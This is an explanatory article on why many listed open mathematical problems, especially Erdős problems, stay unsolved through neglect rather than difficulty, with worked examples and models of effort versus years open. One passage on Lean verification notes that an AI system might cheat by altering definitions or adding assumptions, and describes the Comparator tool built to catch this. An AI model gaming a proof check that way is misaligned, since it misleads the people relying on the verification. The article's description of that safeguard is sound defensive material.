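# Open mathematical problems that are unsolved through neglect rather than difficulty

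## What it means for a listed problem to be open

Mathematicians call a problem open when they know of no proof that settles it. Generations of specialists have tried and failed to solve some open problems. Others have hardly been tried. Someone raised the question in a paper or a letter, a few colleagues read it, and nobody came back to it. OEIS Wiki's *Open problems*, a page attached to an encyclopedia of number sequences, uses a stricter definition, which also requires that mathematicians have little idea of what form a solution might take. That definition fits the famous cases but leaves out many questions that mathematicians list as open, including some that the right expert could have settled quickly.

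The difficulty of a problem is the effort a competent specialist would need, on average, to solve it with the methods now known. A problem is neglected if it has received little serious human effort. A neglected problem may be easy or very hard, and nobody can tell which until somebody tries it. A problem's significance, which is separate from both, is how much mathematicians would value a solution. These distinctions became more important in practice in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems began to solve problems from published lists. A problem on these lists is called "open" whether many experts have failed to solve it or nobody has tried, but solving it is a greater achievement in the first case.

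### Erdős and Bloom's list

Most of the argument concerns questions posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory, the study of the whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks and families of sets. He published more than 1,500 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often offering a prize from his own pocket. Some prizes were $10 or $25, while others ran into the thousands for problems he thought important or difficult.

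Erdős scattered these questions throughout his writings. Fan Chung and Ron Graham collected his problems on graphs (networks of points and lines) in a 1998 book, which UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* continues online. The larger collection began in early 2023, when Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a list for his own use because he could not keep track of which problems had solutions and which everyone had forgotten. He put a couple of hundred problems on a website, erdosproblems.com, using code that ChatGPT wrote. According to Quanta Magazine, he already wondered whether modern techniques unknown to Erdős could resolve many of the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around it.

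In the site's FAQ, Bloom explains that he aims to include only the problems that are interesting by his own standard, which he admits is subjective. He includes any question that carried a cash prize or appeared on one of Erdős's standalone problem lists, but usually leaves out a question about improving a bound if it was only a remark at the end of a technical lemma.

Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) counted 1,105 problems on the site on 31 October 2025, 685 of them open, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies on an OpenAI language model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports 652 open problems out of 1,217 at the end of August 2026. The newest full count, 645 open out of 1,221 on 17 October 2026, comes from Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which charts the data file that Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao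 maintain. Over that year the number of resolved problems rose by 156, but the number of open problems fell by only 40 because the list grew by 116. A claim that a system solved a given share of the open Erdős problems therefore needs a date.

A list of open problems also needs a rule for what counts as open. Of the 645 problems in Willems's count, 593 are open without qualification. A finite computation could in principle settle another 40, in at least one direction. The status of the remaining 12 refers to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Three of those 12 are independent of ZFC, so the axioms can neither prove nor disprove them, and whether to call them unsolved is a choice. In a February discussion on the chat server of the Lean community (2026), Bloom said that when a problem counts as solved is partly a matter of taste, and gave the example of a theorem proved for all large integers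 with a finite check left over.

### What the label means

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote the pages on Erdős problems for Bubeck and colleagues, say that in practice "open" roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question, until he found a solution in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

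When Bloom lists a problem as open on his site, Erdős Problems, he means only that he currently believes it is unsolved. Under each open problem he warns that there may be literature he does not know, and he advises readers to do their own search before spending significant effort on it. He also says that the database is not up to date.

A failed search for a paper may take an afternoon and involve no mathematics, unlike a failed attempt at a proof. The "open" label alone therefore gives no record of who has tried the problem, for how long, by which methods or with what partial results. Bloom's commentary under a problem often supplies some of this history. The site also has counters for users who mark a problem as difficult or tractable, or say they are working on it, but these are of little help so far. In a copy of seven entries on Erdős Problems from December 2025, every counter was at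 "None", including those for problem 143, for which Erdős offered $500 and which three mathematicians had partially resolved in a 2025 paper.

A list of open problems compiled from other sources inherits their uncertainty about which problems are still open. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) brings together 12,151 problem records from 62 collections, and states that an "open" record repeats the source's claim as of a certain date, without an independent check. It marks 46% of the records "unassessed" because their sources asserted no current status. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, applies the same caution to an early AI run over 700 Erdős problems whose "open" status came from the database. Nobody had independently established that each was open.

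### Four reasons for the same label

Some problems are open because they are hard. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, number 508 on Bloom's list, is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7 but have got no further. In a passage that UC San Diego reproduces, Erdős remarks that the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of his favourite problems, and that this may indicate a need for new ideas.

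Others are open because few people tried to solve them. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The solution to Problem 652, for example, follows immediately from published results, so the problem probably stayed open because no specialist had looked at it. Bloom's judgment deserves weight because he knows the list so well. But he was judging problems whose solutions he had seen, and his judgment does not carry over to the remaining problems, where an easy one may look much like a very hard one.

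Some listed problems had already been solved without the list's curators noticing. Problem 1043 concerns a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 and the set of points in the complex plane where its absolute value is at most 1. In 1958, Erdős and two co-authors asked whether this set must have a projection of length at most 2 onto some straight line, along with fifteen other questions. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that it need not, with an example whose projection onto every line is longer than 2.386. His answer appeared in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work was in an earlier paper of his in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper overlooked the result, as Bubeck and colleagues recount.

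Erdős, or at least his readers, could also overlook solutions in his own papers. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333 and announced it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had fully resolved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) note in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

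Finally, the statement on the list may be wrong, or may not be the question its author had in mind. Bloom rewords many problems for clarity, and misprints can occur, as in problem 1041. The site copied problem 75 faithfully from a paper by Erdős, but external experts told Feng and colleagues that Erdős had misstated his own question there. A statement may also be incomplete. Problem 872 describes a two-player game, but Erdős never specified who moves first, which may change the answer.

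Problem 978 shows how much a missing condition can matter. It originally asked whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* with whole-number coefficients has (*k* − 2)-power-free values *f*(*n*) for infinitely many *n*, meaning values with no prime factor repeated *k* − 2 or more times. But if *p*<sup>*k*−2</sup> divides every value of *f* for some prime *p*, then no value is (*k* − 2)-power-free and the answer is trivially no, which is not what Erdős wanted to know. The corrected version excludes this case and also requires that *k* be greater than 3 and not a power of two. Nobody saw that these conditions were needed until there had been several attempts to write the problem in a formal language.

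The four reasons overlap. When few people have tried a problem, a published solution can go unnoticed, or a misprint in the problem's statement can survive for decades, because a specialist working on it seriously would probably have caught either. Better record-keeping can remove the overlooked and misstated problems from a list, but it cannot separate the hard problems from the neglected ones, because that requires knowing what would have happened if people had tried to solve them.

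### Other lists

Erdős's problems get most of the attention, but other fields have their own lists. *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014) covers group theory, the algebra of symmetry. Its first issue appeared in 1965 and its 21st in 2026. It includes an archive of solved problems, so readers can see what became of old questions.

Contributors to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) record sequences of whole numbers, and many entries include conjectures about the pattern. One AI benchmark uses 492 of these conjectures, though Adamczewski and Bloom call their mathematical significance uncertain. *Sequencelib* (2026) describes a project that has translated more than 25,000 OEIS sequences into machine-checkable form and proved over 1.6 million theorems about their values, but proving a theorem about a particular value establishes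 much less than proving a conjecture about the whole sequence.

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library, public since May 2025, draws on all of these sources and several more. Each entry is a statement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. The rest are solved problems and small supporting facts that help test the definitions. Like the older lists, the library labels some solved problems as open. The maintainers froze 100 open statements as a test set and later found that three already had solutions in the literature. Three is a minimum, since other solutions may have gone unnoticed.

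### How an AI system attempts a problem

In the simplest case, a person gives the problem's text to a language model and asks for a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that no answer was known, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Price would then give the proposed solution to a fresh copy of the model, ask it to find errors, and repeat until he had something that looked workable. Companies automate the same loop. The DeepMind agent that Feng and colleagues used has a built-in verifier, which also works in prose and discards most attempts. Mathematicians from outside the relevant specialty filter the remaining attempts, and specialists examine those that pass. The team spent the most time finding out whether a solution was already in print and whether it answered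 the question Erdős had intended.

The alternative is to require a proof in Lean. The problem is then stated as a theorem with the word "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean accepts this placeholder but does not count it as a proof. The AI system must replace it with a complete proof of the statement or its negation. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step down to the axioms. An AI system might cheat by changing the definitions or adding an assumption, so Adamczewski and Bloom use a tool called Comparator to guard against this. It compiles the submission in isolation, confirms that the theorem is identical to a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the entire proof with the kernel.

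A proof checked in Lean is about as certain as mathematics gets, but writing one can take a lot of work. Only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, and a proof that relies on a missing theorem must also prove that theorem from the ground up. A system can therefore find a correct argument and still fail a test that requires a Lean proof. The first proof that settled Erdős's unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model produced in May 2026, took 18 pages of prose. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

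The kernel also cannot check whether the Lean statement matches the problem Erdős intended. If the two differ, a correct proof settles the wrong problem. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 such errors, and because of this risk the maintainers inspect by hand every accepted proof of an open conjecture. People still have to judge whether the result is a resolution, meaning a proof or disproof of the statement as its author intended it, and to search the old journals.

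Suppose the kernel accepts a proof, experts agree that the statement is the one Erdős intended, and nobody finds an earlier solution. Then the problem was open, and the system solved it. Able people may have tried and failed to solve it for forty years, or nobody may have spent even a week on it in that time. The "open" label and the result of the proof check would be the same in either case. Since nobody measured the problem's difficulty, it is unclear what solving it shows about the system.

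## How a problem comes to be neglected

Mathematicians keep no record of the problems they ignore, so most of the evidence about neglect comes from problems that somebody eventually solved. Several of Erdős's questions turned out to have answers already in print, or proofs so short that hardly anyone could have been looking for them.

### Answers that nobody matched to the question

Problem 1089 on Bloom's list comes from a 1975 paper in which Erdős asked how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. In particular, he asked whether this number, divided by *d*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, approaches a limit as *d* grows.

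It does, and the argument is short. Let *s* = *n* − 1, and ask instead how many points can have at most *s* distances between them. The strings of *d* + 1 zeros and ones with exactly *s* ones, treated as points, all lie in a *d*-dimensional slice of (*d* + 1)-dimensional space. Any two of them differ in an even number of places, at most 2*s*, so at most *s* distances occur. There are (*d* + 1 choose *s*) such strings, which gives a lower bound. Bannai, Bannai and Stanton proved an upper bound of (*d* + *s* choose *s*) in 1983. Both bounds, divided by *d*<sup>*s*</sup>, approach 1/*s*! as *d* grows, so the limit is 1/(*n* − 1)!.

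Bannai and Bannai had settled the matter in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. Although they were specialists working on the relevant mathematics within six years of Erdős's question, they apparently did not know he had asked it. Feng and colleagues found the remark only after their AI agent had produced a proof. Papers on the subject use the term "*s*-distance sets", so a search for Erdős's wording could easily miss them.

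Problem 707 was much better known, but its answer still went unnoticed. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. In a perfect difference set modulo *v*, every non-zero remainder on division by *v* occurs exactly once as a difference, as with {1, 2, 4} modulo 7. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in a perfect difference set for some *v*, and offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof. He posed the problem in at least 16 papers between 1976 and 1997, according to *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025). Richard Guy also included it in *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory*.

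Alexeev and Mixon disproved the conjecture with the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. While writing up their result, they happened on a 1947 paper in which Marshall Hall states, in a single sentence after a theorem, that {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4} cannot be enlarged in this way. Hall had published his counterexample 29 years before Erdős first posed the problem. Guy even cites Hall's paper two sentences before he states the conjecture.

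The proof relies on geometry, which may be why number theorists missed it. Suppose a perfect difference set *B* contains 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. Treat the remainders modulo *v* as points, and *B* and its shifted copies as lines. They form a projective plane, a finite geometry in which any two points lie on exactly one line. Each line has *q* + 1 points for some whole number *q*. Call a point *x* absolute if 2*x* belongs to *B*. Then 1, 2 and 4 are absolute, because *B* contains 2, 4 and 8, and all three lie on the line *B*. Hall used results by Baer, which imply that for odd *q* no line has more than two absolute points, so *q* must be even. For even *q* the absolute points make up one whole line, which must be *B* because it contains 1, 2 and 4. So 8 is absolute and *B* contains 16. The difference 3 then occurs twice, as 16 − 13 and as 4 − 1, which is impossible in a perfect difference set.

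All of this is finite geometry. Alexeev and Mixon suggest that the people who solve Erdős problems tend to be good at analytic number theory and the analytic side of combinatorics, and know less about combinatorial designs, the field to which Hall's result belongs. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the proof. A problem can be famous in one field and ignored by the people in another who have the right tools. Problem 707's prize and 16 appearances made it look more thoroughly examined than it was. Soon after the disproof, *Size-4 Counterexamples to the Sidon-Extension Conjecture* (2026) reported counterexamples with only four elements.

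### Too little reward, the wrong moment, too little time

Mathematicians earn credit for papers, and the answer to a minor question may not be worth one. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, a solution to one of the more obscure Erdős problems is rarely worth submitting to a journal, and few papers cite it. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in the article that most of these problems stand alone, so solving one does not necessarily lead to anything else.

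Problem 659 may be an example. The problem is to find *n* points in the plane that determine few distances, at most a constant times *n*/√(log *n*), although any four of them determine at least three. In 2014 Adam Sheffer described on his blog a construction, due to him and Ben Lund, that does nearly all of this but omits one case, a trapezoid whose base is as long as its diagonals. The DeepMind agent's solution is otherwise much the same, but it excludes the trapezoid in one step, because the squared distances between its points are whole numbers and the trapezoid needs two squared distances with an irrational ratio. Sheffer had not tried to solve the whole problem, and his post does not appear to have led anyone to finish it.

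Problem 397, from 1980, asks whether a certain equation between products of binomial coefficients has only finitely many solutions. It has infinitely many, and essentially the same question appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. One commenter on an online forum thought the question "too easy". Feng and colleagues find it plausible that mathematicians also solved the problems that the agent appears to have solved first, but did so years ago and never published the answers because they seemed unimportant. Nobody can check this for proofs that were never written down, so even a thorough literature search cannot establish that a problem was unsolved.

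Sometimes the theorem needed to solve a problem is proved after the problem is posed. In Problem 652, Erdős counts the different distances from each of *n* points in the plane to the others. He asks whether the *k*-th smallest of these counts must be at least α<sub>*k*</sub>√*n* for large *n*, where α<sub>*k*</sub> grows without limit as *k* grows. The proof takes the *k* points with the lowest counts and draws the circles centered at each of them that pass through the other points. If the counts are below α<sub>*k*</sub>√*n*, there are fewer than *k*α<sub>*k*</sub>√*n* circles, and each of the remaining *n* − *k* points lies on *k* of them. A theorem that Pach and Sharir published in 1998 limits how often *n* points can lie on a given number of circles, which implies that α<sub>*k*</sub> grows at least as fast as a constant times *k*<sup>1/4</sup>.

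Erdős's question appeared in print in 1997, the year after his death, and the theorem that answers it appeared in 1998. Nobody knows whether anyone tried the problem and gave up before then, but anyone who did would have had to come back to it to use the theorem. An older theorem of the same kind might also have been enough. More than 25 years passed after the 1998 theorem appeared before anyone is known to have used it to settle the problem.

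It is harder to show that a particular problem was neglected for lack of time, because mathematicians don't record what they would have solved with more of it. Problem 935, from 1976, is a reasonable candidate. Erdős defines the powerful part of a number as the product of the prime powers in its factorization that have exponent at least 2. He asks, among other things, whether the powerful part of *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) can exceed *n*<sup>2</sup> by as large a factor as one likes. It can, and the proof starts from the equation *x*<sup>2</sup> − 8*y*<sup>2</sup> = 1, which has infinitely many solutions in whole numbers. Setting *n* = 8*y*<sup>2</sup> makes *n* + 1 equal to *x*<sup>2</sup>, so both numbers are their own powerful parts and their product already exceeds *n*<sup>2</sup>. It remains to choose the solutions so that *n* + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime.

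Feng and colleagues call this a graduate student exercise and say experts certainly know the argument. They think the right expert could easily have settled every question their agent answered, except possibly Problem 1051, but note that experts have limited time. An expert who spent one working day on each of the roughly 700 problems then open would need almost three years. A specialist could reasonably spend that time on something else, even if many of the problems would take only an afternoon.

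### What people achieved before AI systems joined in

If neglect kept many of these problems open, people should be able to solve some of them once they look. Bloom's website provided a rough test. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed status from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some changed status because someone had rediscovered or checked an old proof. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris Alexeev, who had worked on Problem 707, attributes the faster progress to many people realising they could solve problems they had not previously known about.

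Wouter van Doorn was one of the most active users of the site's comment section, which opened in August 2025. He works for a customer service company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. In 2024 he took six months' leave to do mathematics. In October 2025 he left the first comment on Problem 1102, which Erdős had posed in 1981. It concerns how many terms of a sequence of whole numbers are squarefree after the same number *n* is added to every term. Squarefree numbers, such as 30 but not 18, have no repeated prime factor.

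Early in November van Doorn posted partial progress, made without AI. Terence Tao replied the same day that the argument had a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him within a few messages that it was sound. Van Doorn and Tao (2025) answered several of Erdős's questions in *Growth rates of sequences governed by the squarefree properties of its translates*. They proved, for example, that the sequence has density zero if every shift of it contains only finitely many squarefree numbers. Density zero means that the sequence's share of the whole numbers up to *N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, and here it can shrink as slowly as one likes.

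A question from 1981 led to a paper about two months after it received its first comment. *Acta Arithmetica* published the paper, van Doorn and Tao (2026), in July 2026, so at least some neglected problems are substantial enough for a journal. But the case is weak evidence of what amateurs can do alone, since van Doorn worked with Tao, one of the best mathematicians alive. Partial contributions are more typical. Sawhney, in *On A ⊆ [N] such that ab+1 is never squarefree*, settles Problem 848 for all sufficiently large *N* and credits van Doorn, Weisenberg and Cambie with substantial earlier progress.

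The 111 changes are the best available comparison for AI results because they come from the same list, with the same curator, in a period when AI systems contributed little to the mathematics. The main difference from before was that people could now find the problems. If an AI system solves a few dozen, it may have done no more than the website's readers would have done given a little more time. In the eleven and a half months from 31 October 2025 to 17 October 2026, with people and AI systems both at work, the number of resolved problems rose from 420 to 576. That is between 13 and 14 a month, which at face value is more than double the earlier pace.

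The figure of 111 should not be taken at face value, because the list kept changing. *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, a weblog post by escabeche (2024), gives 589 problems in April 2024, 159 of them solved. The lecture slides *The problem solving legacy of Paul Erdos* give 946 about two years after the site's launch. A problem that Bloom added in July 2025 had only weeks to be counted among the 111, so nobody can turn that number into a success rate. Solutions probably also reach the list faster now, because the site takes each problem's status from a wiki that other people can update, as Bloom told the Lean community in February 2026.

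Other differences make the comparison unfair to AI systems. People choose the problems that appeal to them, presumably including the ones that look easiest, so the problems left for later solvers are harder on average (depletion). No one can extend the human baseline past 2025 either. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because AI has made it pointless. Tao has also stepped back from the site's community. With fewer such people at work, a low count of recent human solutions is weak evidence of what people could have solved.

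Bloom wanted the easier problems to be solved, because he hoped the difficult ones left over would show the limits of mathematical knowledge. If effort and methods had stayed constant, the rate of solutions would have fallen as the easier problems ran out. Instead the rate rose, because more people came to the site and AI systems improved, and Bloom kept adding problems. The 645 problems still open in October 2026 therefore include the difficult ones he hoped to be left with and an unknown number that nobody has yet tried properly to solve.

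### The Kourovka Notebook

Neglect should be less common in the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of group theory problems, than among Erdős's problems. The Notebook's editors have published new issues since 1965, so specialists in one field have seen its questions repeatedly, whereas Erdős's were scattered over hundreds of papers in several fields. The available evidence does not test this expectation. Yao and colleagues assembled 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. Sixteen came from the Notebook and 40 from Bloom's list of Erdős problems.

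Those 16 solutions show that long-standing questions in group theory were also solved in 2026, but not that the questions had been neglected, because the collection does not measure how much effort each had received. Yao and colleagues also excluded any problem for which they found an earlier solution. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes cases like Problems 707 and 1089, which are the clearest evidence of neglect among the Erdős problems. Finding out whether the Notebook has the same pattern would require checking how many of its solved problems already had answers in print and how many were solved by the first specialist who tried.

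## Why years open measure difficulty badly

Few people record how many hours mathematicians have spent on a problem, but the year someone posed it is often on record, so announcements tend to give the problem's age. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-generated results on problems that "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, 2026). Specialists may have tried and failed to solve these problems during that decade, or they may have been working on something else.

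### A model with two kinds of problem

A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how weakly a problem's age can reflect the effort spent on it. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and nobody can tell which is which from the statement. An easy problem takes a specialist 20 hours on average, and a hard one takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Suppose also that each hour of work on a given problem has the same chance of solving it, however many hours came before. Solving times for each kind then follow an exponential distribution. If a problem takes *m* hours on average, the chance that it remains unsolved after *E* hours of work is *e*<sup>−*E*/*m*</sup>.

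After 10 hours of work, an easy problem is still unsolved with probability *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.607, and a hard one with probability 0.9995. Both kinds were equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule the chance that an unsolved problem is easy is 0.607/(0.607 + 0.9995), or about 38%, down only from 50%. After 200 hours, an easy problem is still unsolved with probability *e*<sup>−10</sup>, about 0.000045, and a hard one with probability 0.99, so the chance that an unsolved problem is easy is about 0.005%.

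This calculation does not depend on how long a problem has been open. A problem that has had 10 hours of work in 45 years may well be easy, while one that has had 200 hours in two years is, under these assumptions, almost surely hard. Ranking them by age would wrongly treat the older problem as the harder one.

The 38% depends heavily on the starting guess about how many problems on the list are easy. If the guess were 90%, a problem would still have an 85% chance of being easy after ten hours without success. If it were 10%, the chance would be 6%. After 200 hours without success, the starting guess hardly matters, because even a guess of 90% leaves only a 0.04% chance that the problem is easy. An estimate of difficulty for a problem that people have barely tried therefore mostly reflects what the estimator already believed about the list.

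### Problems of every difficulty

Real lists are not so neatly divided. In an interview with Wong in *The Edge of Mathematics*, Tao described the Erdős problems as a small core of high-profile questions and a "long tail of very obscure problems", and said AI had been solving the easiest of these. A more realistic model gives each problem its own solving rate λ, the chance of a solution per hour of work, so its average solving time is 1/λ hours. The rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with density proportional to λ<sup>*a*−1</sup>*e*<sup>−*b*λ</sup>. The shape *a* controls how widely the rates spread, and *b*, measured in hours, sets their scale.

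A problem with rate λ is still unsolved after *E* hours of work with probability *e*<sup>−λ*E*</sup>. Multiplying the density by this factor gives λ<sup>*a*−1</sup>*e*<sup>−(*b*+*E*)λ</sup>, which is again a gamma distribution, with *b* + *E* in place of *b*. The original distribution has mean *a*/*b*, so the expected solving rate after *E* hours without success is *a*/(*b* + *E*). The share of problems still unsolved after *E* hours is (*b*/(*b* + *E*))<sup>*a*</sup>, and the chance that one of these is solved in the next *h* hours is 1 − ((*b* + *E*)/(*b* + *E* + *h*))<sup>*a*</sup>.

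If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 50, again as an illustration, the average solving time is below 37 hours for one problem in ten, above 220 hours for half, and above 6,300 hours for one in ten. A problem that nobody has tried has a 29% chance of being solved in the next 50 hours of work. That chance falls to 26% after 10 hours of failed work, 8.7% after 200 and 2.3% after 1,000. An untried problem needs 150 hours of work for an even chance of a solution, while one still unsolved after 1,000 hours needs another 3,150.

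Including problems of intermediate difficulty makes the conclusion about the two-year-old problem less extreme. After 200 failed hours, the chance that its average solving time is under 200 hours is 11%, down from 48% at the start. The probability was tiny in the two-class model because that model assumed no problem has an average solving time between 20 and 20,000 hours. In both models, failed effort is the evidence of difficulty, and years matter only to the extent that people spent them working on the problem.

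The Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to choose between causes, took a similar approach to research in general. It used simple models to estimate how likely extra work is to solve problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within an order of magnitude.

### Depletion

The gamma model also shows why a list becomes harder as people solve its problems. Suppose a list starts with 1,000 untried problems, and every open problem gets 50 hours of work in each round.

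| Round | Open at the start | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 293 | 29% |
| 2 | 707 | 130 | 18% |
| 3 | 577 | 77 | 13% |
| 4 | 500 | 53 | 11% |
| 21 | 218 | 5 | 2.3% |

The success rate falls between rounds because problems with high solving rates tend to leave the list first, even though no problem has become harder and the solvers have not become worse. A solver who joined in the fourth round and was as good as those in the first would solve 11% of the list instead of 29%, so a fair comparison between solvers has to account for the problems already solved.

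How sharply the rate falls depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. With the two-class list, the first round solves 46% of the problems and the third solves less than 1%, because almost every easy problem has been solved by then. A sudden stop would therefore suggest a gap between easy and hard problems, while a slow decline would suggest a continuous range of difficulty.

According to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of an interview that Patel published as *Terence Tao*, Tao said in March 2026 that AI systems had helped solve about 50 problems from a large set but that progress had since plateaued. He said that solutions in a single attempt were becoming rarer and that several large-scale attempts had failed to extend the gains. This pattern could mean that few easy problems were left or that the systems had reached the limit of their ability. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August OpenAI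 announced solutions to three more of Erdős's problems by Astra, its then unreleased model. The plateau in March therefore reflected the limits of the systems of the time as well as the problems that were left.

Bloom also continues to add problems, which can keep the list's overall success rate from falling even as the older entries get steadily harder to solve.

### Where the model fails

In the model, every hour of work is a new chance to solve the problem, but mathematicians often try the same idea as their predecessors. Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, had thought about it for seven years and consulted several leading experts, according to remarks of his quoted on the forum Hacker News. An AI system then found a proof that Lichtman called "strikingly compact".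 In Nature, he compared it to a chess opening that nobody had thought of because of "human aesthetics and convention".

As an invented example, suppose that people had spent 1,000 hours on such a problem, 990 of them on an approach that could never work, and that the right approach takes 20 hours on average. Counting all 1,000 hours, the chance that the problem would still be unsolved is *e*<sup>−50</sup>, or practically zero. But only ten of those hours tested the right approach, so the true chance is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%. Problem 1196 may not have been easy in this sense. Lichtman also said that the construction is quite special among many similar variations, so finding it may have been hard even though the finished proof is short. A contributor to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of open problems for testing AI, expects serious study to be a sign of at least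 some difficulty, but warns that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until someone found a surprisingly simple proof.

New methods also change the solving rate. Any failed attempts at Problem 652 before Pach and Sharir published their theorem in 1998 are weak evidence of how difficult it is now. In 2026, after OpenAI's model settled the unit distance problem, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine. Erdős had conjectured that for any set of numbers, either the sums or the products of its members must be numerous. The four found a set of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than expected, but the conjecture for whole numbers remains open. In the model, a problem that has survived 1,000 hours of work with the old methods has a 2.3% chance of being solved in the next 50, but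 a powerful new method could raise that chance towards the 29% of an untried problem.

Solvers also differ in how much they can achieve in an hour. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, says he twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT 5.6 Pro then solved at its first attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Even the same AI model can give different results for different users. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes two open problems, first posed in 2015, on which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had made only partial progress. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then obtained a solution to one of them from the same model. The computer scientist had worked on the problems and passed them to various people over the years, but admits to not knowing how hard anyone else had tried, so even the person who posed a problem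 may not know the value of *E*.

Failed AI attempts make years open an even worse measure of difficulty, because they are also effort and few outsiders hear of them. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that people announce successes but not failures, and often do not disclose the number of attempts. For example, OpenAI said that each of its ten results cost less than $2,000 in computing at the prices of an existing model, but Willison points out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

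Low effort can be a sign of difficulty. A specialist may read a problem, see within ten minutes that no known method comes close, and move on. If a hundred specialists did this over 45 years, they would have spent about 17 hours in total. The model would treat the problem as barely tried, although a hundred informed people had judged it out of reach. The model can also overstate difficulty, because a failed attempt may leave half a proof for the next person, and the exponential assumption does not account for such progress.

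Finally, some statements may be undecidable, like the three on Bloom's list that are independent of ZFC. Such statements have a solving rate of zero, but the gamma distribution does not allow for a group of problems with a rate of exactly zero. If 1% of an untried list were undecidable and the rest followed the gamma model above, about 4.4% of the problems still open after 1,000 hours each would be undecidable, and more effort would raise that share. Someone might still prove that a statement is undecidable, but most solvers look for a proof or disproof.

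### How long conjectures stay open

Two studies have tried to measure how many years conjectures stay open. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses a list of conjectures that the group found on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020, with the years in which mathematicians proposed and resolved them. A simple average of solving times would leave out the conjectures that are still open, so the group used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each of these up to its present age. For each age at which someone resolved a conjecture, the method calculates what share of the conjectures open just before that age stayed open. Multiplying these shares together gives a curve of survival over time. The curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years.

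Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also could not reject an exponential distribution, but their rate was 0.01 a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69 years. A famous conjecture has about a 6% chance of being solved within the next decade on the AI Impacts curve, and just under 10% at Hisano and Sornette's rate.

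If either exponential were right, a conjecture's age would not help predict how much longer it will stay open. A conjecture open for 200 years would be as likely to be resolved in the next decade as one open for 20. Taken at face value, these studies therefore don't support the idea that the oldest problems are the hardest.

Bergal lists several ways the sample may mislead. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and a conjecture may be famous because it was especially hard. Hisano and Sornette conclude that they had too little data, from a process that changed too much over time, to get a meaningful result. In particular, the growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution.

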